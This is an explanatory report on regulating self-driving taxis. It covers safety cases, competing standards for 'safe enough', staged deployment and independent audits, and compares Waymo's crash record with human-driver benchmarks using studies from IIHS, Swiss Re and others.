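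Some people would oppose self-driving taxis even if they were proven safe. In an American survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 42 percent of respondents rejected them when told to assume they were completely safe, according to CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem*. Some may have been thinking of drivers' jobs, and others may not have believed the taxis would be safe.

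## The case for requiring proof of safety first

Others would let driverless cars operate, but only as widely as the evidence so far supports. A company would start with a few cars in conditions it had tested well. To get permission for more cars, more streets or worse weather, it would have to show that its cars had operated safely at the previous stage. This position overlaps with the other two but differs in placing the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its cars are safe before each expansion. The government doesn't have to show that they are dangerous.

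### Who holds this position

The best-known advocate is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that self-driving cars should at least have a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers, but that a company that reaches this rate shouldn't have to wait for a lower one. He would add other requirements, such as obeying traffic law and driving defensively, and a company couldn't make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another.

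Part of the case for requiring proof of safety first is that a human driver does more than drive. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards assume a person is supervising the vehicle, and that removing the person greatly widens what safety has to cover. A taxi driver will notice smoke or a door that hasn't closed even if nobody listed those as driving tasks, but the designers of a driverless car have to think of such problems in advance.

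Koopman can be too pessimistic. In his congressional testimony (Koopman, 2023), he expected self-driving technology to take at least 5 years to mature, and perhaps 25. Three years later, Waymo had about 4,000 cars on the road. But he was talking about safety at large scale, and 4,000 cars aren't enough to show whether the technology has achieved that.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has argued that automation replaces human mistakes at the wheel with human mistakes in the code. NACTO, the city transportation officials' association, includes her October 2025 talk on the hazards of self-driving on its reading list for city staff.

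NACTO's own recommendations are mostly about data. It wants cities to require data sharing for any permit, because companies are unlikely to share much otherwise. At a minimum, it says, a city should ask for a map of the service area, the number of cars, the miles driven with and without passengers, reports of incidents, and where trips begin and end. A city that can't issue permits can still use its approval of charging depots as leverage. Trip data is more useful for planning than for judging safety, so NACTO is asking for more than proof that the cars are safe.

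NACTO also says companies must cope with streets as they are, including aging infrastructure and temporary traffic plans. On that view, a company whose car misreads a badly marked construction zone can't blame the city for the markings.

### How a safety case works

The usual form of proof is a safety case, which California's 2026 rules already require. In it, the developer makes a claim about what the system will do and under what conditions. The developer then breaks that claim into smaller ones, argues why they are enough to establish it, and supports the smallest claims with evidence, such as test results.

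Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree, using a method called Goal Structuring Notation. This makes missing branches easier to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the method covers an argument's structure and gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

A company making a good safety case therefore also looks for reasons the case might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) defines them as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim, and lists incorrect assumptions, incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions among their causes. They can turn up at any time, including during a regulator's audit or years after the product goes on sale. The company then has to fix the system, find better evidence or make a narrower claim. If it can't show that its cars see well enough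 in heavy rain, for example, it can take heavy rain out of the operating domain.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that manufacturers used to make the safety case for driver assistance by compiling the documents that engineering standards call for, but that automated driving also needs an argument for how the evidence shows that the system is safe.

The main American standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the safety organization UL first published in 2020. It lists topics a safety case should cover and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular road test, so two companies could both follow it and aim for different levels of safety. Koopman originated the standard, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, so he isn't a neutral judge when he says companies should have to conform to industry standards.

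Waymo uses safety cases too. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the company's approach, a case includes the methods, measures and test results, in much more detail than companies usually give in public safety reports. Residents therefore tend to see the conclusion without most of the reasoning behind it.

### An example: the stopped school bus

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do so, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

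Suppose a company claims that, anywhere in its service area, its cars will stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. To support this claim, the company might divide it into four parts.

| Smaller claim | Evidence the company could offer | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes the bus and its lights | Recordings of thousands of stops in rain, glare and darkness | Nearly all the recordings show one school district's buses, and the next district's have different lights |
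| The software knows when the law requires a stop | Tests on roads with and without a median, where the rules for oncoming traffic can differ | The map still shows a median that the city has removed |
| The car stops and stays stopped | Track tests with a real bus and child-sized dummies | After a long wait, the software decides that the bus has broken down and drives around it |
| Remote staff won't send the car past the bus | Records of every remote instruction given near a bus | A worker with a blurry video feed tells the car that the lights are off |

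The company also has to say how often failure is acceptable. If its cars met 3,000 stopped school buses and illegally passed none of them, a standard statistical rule would give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a day would still pass one illegally about every five school days. The rule holds only if the 3,000 encounters were a fair sample of what the fleet will meet, so running one simulated bus encounter 3,000 times would prove very little.

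Once the cars are in service, each illegal pass is a possible defeater, whether or not it hurts anyone. The company would have to find out which of the four smaller claims had failed, fix the fault and repeat the tests. In the meantime, it could keep its cars away from bus routes when children are traveling to and from school, a much smaller restriction than taking the whole fleet off the road.

### What counts as safe enough

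A safety case has to meet a standard, but people who agree on requiring proof disagree about what that standard should be. The table lists three options and shows how each would apply to school buses.

| Standard | What the company must show | Applied to stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on comparable roads | Some illegal passes are acceptable if total injuries fall |
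| As good as a careful driver | The car behaves as a sober, attentive, law-abiding person would | The car stops whenever such a person would |
| No unreasonable risk to any group | No identifiable group is in substantially more danger than before | Children at bus stops are no worse off, however much safer everyone else is |

Most of the industry's safety claims use the average-driver standard. It measures how many people get hurt, which matters most, and it doesn't demand perfection. But the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than most sober adults. The standard also doesn't account for who gets hurt. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022. Tripling that number would still bring total deaths down from about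 40,000 a year to around 22,500, so the cars would easily pass the average-driver test.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge people by this standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Act requires the transport secretary to publish principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency crews. The consultation on these principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the final version does not appear to be out yet.

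The law reform bodies that reviewed the subject for the government asked about three possible safety standards. Self-driving cars could be required to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later consultation, 56 percent supported the careful-driver standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

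The British proposal would test how a vehicle drives and sets no target for its crash rate. The government reasons that officials have to decide before the cars are in wide use, and that trials in Britain will be too small to produce a reliable crash rate any time soon. Government agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, and it defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to train as a driving examiner.

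Behavior tests have a weakness too, since they are less reliable for software than for people. When a teenager handles one roundabout well, an examiner can fairly assume the next one will go well too. Software may handle the first and fail at the second because of an odd lane marking, so it needs many more tests than a person, including some its developers haven't seen.

A rule protecting every group is hard to put into practice. Groups can be as broad as pedestrians or as narrow as motorcyclists turning left at night, and the narrower the group, the less data there is. If a regulator checked 20 groups using the usual statistical threshold, about one would look worse off by chance alone. The rule can also lead to more deaths. A fleet that prevented 50 deaths among drivers and caused two more among cyclists would fail it until the company fixed the problem with cyclists. The rule works best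 if a failure triggers an investigation, and the regulator suspends the fleet only if the extra danger is large or the company can't reduce it.

Britain combines all three standards. The Act also requires the principles to aim for safer roads overall, and under the sixth draft principle vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

California's rules and the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, both use the standard of "unreasonable risk", which is easy to confuse with the protection of groups. In car safety engineering, a vehicle without unreasonable risk is roughly one that is not dangerous enough to be recalled, according to Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*. A recall needs a specific defect, and there might not be one if a whole fleet drove like an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions and poor judgment, even though the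 streets could become more dangerous.

Koopman would combine even more requirements than Britain. He wants robotaxis to drive as defensively as a competent professional and never do anything a human driver could lose their license for. He also says they shouldn't add to deaths per person by increasing traffic or drawing riders away from safer buses and trains. That last requirement may be good transport policy, but it doesn't test how well the car drives, so a city could use it to refuse a car that drives perfectly well. Koopman also wants everyone affected to have a say in setting the thresholds, and a group opposed to all driverless cars could ask for a threshold that no company could meet.

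### Getting evidence without full deployment

The hardest practical objection is that the best evidence comes from driving on public roads without a safety operator, which the government won't yet allow. Simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. Tests with a safety operator don't show what would have happened if nobody had taken over. If a government demands proof of a low injury rate before it allows any driverless cars, no new company can provide it.

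The usual reply is to expand in stages. Simulation, track tests and supervised driving can justify a small driverless fleet, and that fleet's record can justify a larger one. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, also recommends combining virtual tests, track tests and trials on real roads. California's permits already work roughly this way, and Washington's failed bill would have too.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if a new system turns out to be dangerous. Suppose human drivers in a city have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and a new system has twice that rate, but nobody knows it yet. If each car drives 160 miles a day, a fleet of 100 would cause about one more serious crash a year than human drivers would over the same distance. A fleet of 4,000 would cause about 47 more.

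A stage small enough to be safe is too small to show whether the cars cause fewer serious injuries. The 100 cars would have had about two serious crashes where human drivers would have had one, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Regulators would have to rely on more frequent events, such as running red lights, braking hard or passing stopped school buses. These are imperfect guides, since a car that brakes hard may be avoiding someone else's mistake, but they would reveal many faults before anyone got badly hurt.

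A post on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each software update, which might come weekly, could invalidate the experience gained with the previous version. Sending a company back to the first stage after every update could mean starting over every week, so a more workable rule would match the new tests to the change. If an update affected how cars respond to flashing lights, the company would repeat its school-bus tests, but a new color for the passenger screen would require no new tests.

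Staged permission can also turn into a ban if nobody approves the next stage. To prevent that, a government would have to publish the conditions for each stage in advance and decide on applications by a deadline. It would also have to count a company's record in similar cities, so that a system that had driven 200 million miles didn't have to start with as few cars as a newcomer.

### Who checks the company's work

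The other main objection is that a company writes its own safety case. It chooses the tests, decides which results to include, and loses money if the car is judged unsafe. Koopman (2023) called who decides when to deploy, and on what basis, the top ethical issue in the field, and noted that independent technical oversight was missing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to have a safety case for each version of its system. The case would have to describe the hardware, the operating domain, the company's criteria for acceptable performance, and how the system responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. But the company would have to give the case to NHTSA only if the agency asked. It would not need approval before selling or deploying its cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate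 Autonomous Vehicles*.

Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that an earlier draft made the safety case "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves", grade themselves and never have to hand in. The last part is exaggerated, because NHTSA could demand to see the safety case. The objection is still strong, because just having a safety case would protect a company from some state bans.

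The bill's wording would make it hard for NHTSA to fail any company. Federal safety standards must use objective terms, but Sidley points out that the bill's test is whether systems respond "appropriately" and give "sufficient" warning. A company could say that its cars respond appropriately to school buses without stating how many they pass. NHTSA has started work on a possible remedy. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, plans tests of specific driving skills that would show a manufacturer "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, Claims Journal reported in July 2026. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

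Supporters of requiring proof first would add an independent audit. The company would still write the safety case, since it knows the system best, but an outside engineer would look for reasons the case might be wrong and run tests that the company hadn't chosen. In the school-bus example, the auditor might borrow a bus from another district and park it on a curve at dusk.

An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor and billing the company. It could also publish the main claims, the accepted failure rates and any objections the auditor still had, while keeping the software secret. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) supports independent verification but argues that it is unlikely, because no major company wants it while companies can certify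 their own cars. The same article criticizes consumer groups for demanding evidence while ignoring Waymo's published, peer-reviewed studies. That criticism is fair, but Waymo employees wrote the main crash study, which is another reason for an independent audit.

Other governments are going further than the SELF DRIVE Act would. In Britain, the transport secretary will decide whether to authorize a vehicle and must report every year on how authorized vehicles perform. A proposed United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, would have authorities examine a manufacturer's safety case, its test methods and how it manages safety.

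Even a good review will miss some problems. California had approved Waymo's driverless service, but the cars still drove into freeway construction zones. An audit before deployment can catch a weak argument or a missing test, but the government also needs continuing reports from the company and the power to shrink its fleet when evidence from the road undermines the safety argument.

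## Whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they have done most of their driving. Waymo's own data, an insurance study and an outside study all show this, though their estimates of the gap vary. There is too little public data on Tesla and Zoox for outsiders to judge their cars, and even for Waymo there is little data on deaths, freeway driving and driving in snow.

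### How the comparison works

Researchers compare driverless fleets with human drivers by crashes per mile. The human benchmark has to cover similar streets and the same kinds of crash. Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties it serves, excluding freeways and non-passenger vehicles.

Some streets in a county are more dangerous than others, so Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers do 2 percent of their driving downtown and Waymo does 20 percent of its driving there. The human crash rate downtown then gets 20 percent of the weight in the benchmark instead of 2 percent. Without this step, a company would look too dangerous if it drove mostly on busy downtown streets and too safe if it kept to quiet suburbs.

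NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police figure for these crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. It does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Because Waymo has to report all of its own crashes, those comparisons probably understate slightly how well its cars do against human drivers.

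Another mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company reports its own cars' crashes and miles, so its rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, which was 3.3 per million miles in 2022. The national rate of crashes was 1.9 per million miles, and using it would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as they are.

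The main crash studies count every crash a driverless car is in, whoever caused it. Deciding fault takes judgment, and a company has a reason to blame the other driver. Counting every crash also helps researchers detect a car that often gets hit because it brakes at strange moments. But Waymo leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash won't appear in the comparison.

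### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas. The company reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8 percent. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The table gives approximate counts, calculated the same way, for this and other kinds of crash.

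| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle rear-ended another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
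| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Dividing the expected crashes by 271.3 million miles gives the human crash rates behind Waymo's claims. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, and about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.7 million miles. At those rates, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 22 years and in a serious-injury crash about once every 390 years. The injured person could be anyone in the crash, so the driver's own risk of injury is lower.

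Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have affected the estimated reduction. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent for serious crashes and about 79 to 85 percent for all injury crashes, where the counts are larger. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and some reports arrive late, so the count of three could rise.

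An error in the benchmark for human drivers could affect the comparison more than chance. But even if the true human rate of serious crashes were only a quarter of Waymo's estimate, human drivers would still have had 14 or 15 such crashes in the same amount of driving, compared with Waymo's 3.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as its fleet has grown. Waymo researchers found 80 percent fewer than for human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections. In the 2026 data, the reduction in injury crashes is slightly larger for those involving only one vehicle (97 percent) than for those at intersections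 (96 percent). It is smallest for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

A total that goes back to 2020 could hide a recent decline in safety. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a 94 percent reduction, which also implies three actual crashes. Waymo therefore drove roughly 50 million more miles between April and June without adding a serious crash to its count. It added about 28 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 160 implied by the benchmark.

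### The Insurance Institute's study

The most important outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied federal crash reports from July 2021 through December 2024. They removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

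The researchers began with 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter because the automated system was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or nothing that counted as a crash had happened. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

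Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on the researchers' judgment of short, often vague descriptions. They checked their judgments against the federal data, which listed police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" group and 68 percent of the clear cases. They concluded that their method probably overstated how many crashes reached the police. But applying those percentages to all 736 crashes gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted.

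If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them instead of 64. Waymo's advantage would then shrink from 68 to 59 percent, which is still large. The original figure could still be right, because police can be involved in a crash without filing a report, and officers may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car.

The Institute is independent of Waymo, but Teoh and Kidd worked with several Waymo researchers on a checklist for this kind of study. They say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", and that their results apply only to Waymo in the places they studied.

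### The dispute over the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's figure is 1.49. The next table compares Waymo's own injury-crash rate per million miles through June 2026 with each.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | IIHS's human rate, 2021–2024 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
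| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 1.49 | 55% |

Unreported crashes explain part of the difference. Dividing the Institute's 1.49 by 0.68, as Waymo does to account for them, gives about 2.2. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, especially in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the Institute's. The Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because federal traffic estimates are reported by urban area. During the study, Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, on dense streets where people crash more often per mile.

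Waymo's benchmark therefore suits San Francisco better, but the 90 percent reduction there depends heavily on a weighting method that Waymo's researchers developed. The company publishes crash counts and mileage for small map areas, so other researchers can redo the calculation with different weights. The 32 percent correction is also a national figure, and drivers in some cities may report more of their crashes than drivers in others.

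With the Institute's rates for human drivers, Waymo's cars still have about half as many injury crashes, or fewer. That comparison is biased against Waymo because it includes minor injuries that someone only alleged after a Waymo crash, but includes injuries from human drivers' crashes only if they reached a police report. The true reduction probably lies between the two sets of figures.

In San Francisco, Waymo also had its weakest result among the large cities in the Institute's main comparison, with only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that uneven police reporting may be the reason. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police records omit many crashes that caused only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. The Institute's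 injury figures support this explanation, because Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, about the same reduction as elsewhere.

Streetsblog's headline also calls the average human driver too low a bar. But nobody can yet calculate the crash rate of careful drivers in a particular city, because no agency knows how many miles people drive sober, even though police reports may show that a driver in a crash was drunk.

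### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide evidence about crashes that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Those counts are 88 and 92 percent lower than expected for human drivers, who would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

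Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This tests whether Waymo's cars do well simply because they are newer than most and have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries, so new equipment explains little of the difference.

People usually file liability claims against whoever they think was responsible for a crash, so a driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo may never file one. This makes the study a useful complement to the crash counts, which ignore fault. But the study counted only two injury claims, which is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent, and more claims could follow because some injured people file long after a crash.

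NAMIC, an insurance trade group, says insurers need more credible data on how often claims occur, how large they are, what caused the crashes and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Repair costs matter a lot in setting premiums but little in deciding whether to allow the cars. A robotaxi could be expensive to insure because a scrape ruins a costly sensor, even if it rarely hurts anyone.

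### How driverless cars crash

The mix of crash types can show whether a lower crash rate comes from better driving. Jang's crash-type study compared this mix instead of the rate, so it needed no mileage data and could include every company that reports to NHTSA. It used a language model to sort the companies' written crash descriptions into standard categories, then compared the crashes from 2021–2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers.

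The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent of the human share, depending on which minor crashes the study left out. Both findings fit Waymo's data, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most. But about four-fifths of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, so the study is only weak evidence about other companies' cars.

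In rear-end crashes, excluding trivial ones, driverless cars also struck the car in front only about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one driver who strikes and one who is struck.

A car that brakes too abruptly could also have a high ratio of being rear-ended to rear-ending others, because it would get hit more often. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that Waymo's cars get hit more often. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although the uncertainty range includes no difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

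Claims about blame deserve more caution because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had done the striking. The language model, working from the companies' text, identified only 7 of them. Teoh's team used similar text to judge that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes, so the true number could be higher than 10. This possible undercount doesn't affect the crash rates, which include all 64 crashes.

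### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, while a Waymo is often empty. In the Institute's study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury.

Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, however. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's advantage is the same 82 percent in airbag-deployment crashes as in injury crashes.

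The empty miles matter more when measuring injuries per useful trip. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles have no rider, so each mile with a rider requires about 1.9 miles of driving. If that holds everywhere, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, which is still 66 percent below Waymo's human benchmark. Taxis and Uber drivers also drive empty between passengers, so comparing Waymo with them would favor it more than comparing it with private cars.

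### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars from 2021 through 2024. They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same areas, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, so the absence of any is very little evidence that driverless cars are safer.

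Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so no more than three can have been fatal, unless it was still waiting for police reports. If Waymo's true rate matched that of human drivers, it would still have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time by chance.

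There are indirect reasons to expect driverless cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Drinking and texting don't impair Waymo's software, which the company designs to follow the speed limit. In one study, Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The test wasn't independent, and because it used only crashes that human drivers had caused, it couldn't reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make, such as driving into a construction zone because the map is out of date.

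### Other companies

Cruise is the clearest example of why the industry shouldn't be judged by one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco. Counting even very minor crashes, Waymo had 14.1 per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later commercial service, both more than four times Waymo's rate.

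Waymo drove only about a million miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Still, both drove in the same city under the same reporting rules, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons with human drivers. Both also held California permits. A city that admitted Cruise in 2023 because of Waymo's record would have made a serious mistake, but a ban would have kept out Waymo too.

The Institute couldn't calculate a comparable crash rate for Zoox because Zoox, like every company but Waymo, doesn't publish its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Institute found 53 Zoox crashes in the federal reports through 2024 and judged that 10 might have been worth reporting to the police. It classified none of them as driverless.

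Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in Electrek. At the human rates derived above, people would have had about 1.4 injury crashes and fewer than 0.1 serious ones over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have no injury crashes about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that Tesla's cars were safer.

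Tesla has data from billions of miles driven with a person supervising, but those data show how safely the person and the software drive together, not how safely the software drives alone. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar, so the safety record of Waymo's cars is weak evidence of how safe Tesla's are.

### Whether a good record carries over to a new city

The Institute's study included too few crashes in Austin to show whether Waymo's record elsewhere carried over to that city. Waymo's cars had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, a rate 3 percent higher than that of human drivers. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

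The later results are much better. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance by Waymo's benchmark, or about 30 by the Institute's lower rate.

Jang's pricing study still ranks Austin worst of four cities, with 10.2 reported crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, compared with 2.9 in Phoenix. These include many minor crashes, and the Austin mileage is almost certainly too low. Jang divided Waymo's total miles according to each city's share since the service began, which underestimates recent mileage in a new, fast-growing city. This method gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but Waymo's published totals imply that its Austin cars drove about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

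Atlanta was a better test because Waymo had settled its method elsewhere before it first published results there. Over the first 5.4 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo's announcement, said the consistency across locations strengthened the conclusions.

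Those results give some reason for optimism about Boston. But Waymo chose its five areas and decided when its cars were ready for each, so the areas aren't a random sample of American cities. The record shows that Waymo has been good at choosing where to expand. It would be less useful for predicting what would happen if a company entered a difficult city early because a competitor was about to.

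Jang also tried to predict crash rates in new cities from their similarity to cities where Waymo already drives. The method compares small areas by their roads, land use, population and past crashes. Boston was most similar to San Francisco, scoring 0.87 out of 1, while Denver resembled Austin and Phoenix.

The resulting forecast for Boston was 1.2 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 8.3. The upper end is nearly 60 times the lower, so the forecast would be little help to a city council. The estimate of 1.2 is also hard to believe, because it is about a sixth of the rate Jang calculated for San Francisco, supposedly the city most similar to Boston.

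Jang tested the approach by predicting each city's rate from the other three, and using similarity predicted the rates no better than treating all cities alike. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about 12 cities to find out whether similarity helps. Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, so the main obstacle may soon be a lack of published mileage rather than too few cities.

Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safely its cars drive in snow, because the five areas it covers get almost none. The human benchmark doesn't include snow driving either. Snow can hide lane markings and cover sensors, and it lengthens stopping distances for every car. A summer without crashes in Boston would be good evidence that the cars can handle the city's confusing streets, but it wouldn't show whether they can handle its winter snow.

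Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them, and the Institute's study excludes them because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. The 82 percent reduction therefore can't be used to judge whether California was right to take Waymo's cars off its freeways in November.

### What would settle the question

The most useful change would be requiring every company to report its miles as well as its crashes. The Institute wants monthly mileage for each location, with separate totals for miles driven with and without a person supervising the car. NHTSA could add this to its crash-reporting order. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox as they do for Waymo, and a state could admit one company without having to trust the others.

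The Institute also wants one clear record per crash and fewer blacked-out descriptions. Its researchers had to read every description by hand, which won't be practical once there are many thousands of crashes. IIHS president David Harkey said the results so far show that driverless cars are safer on a limited scale, but that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

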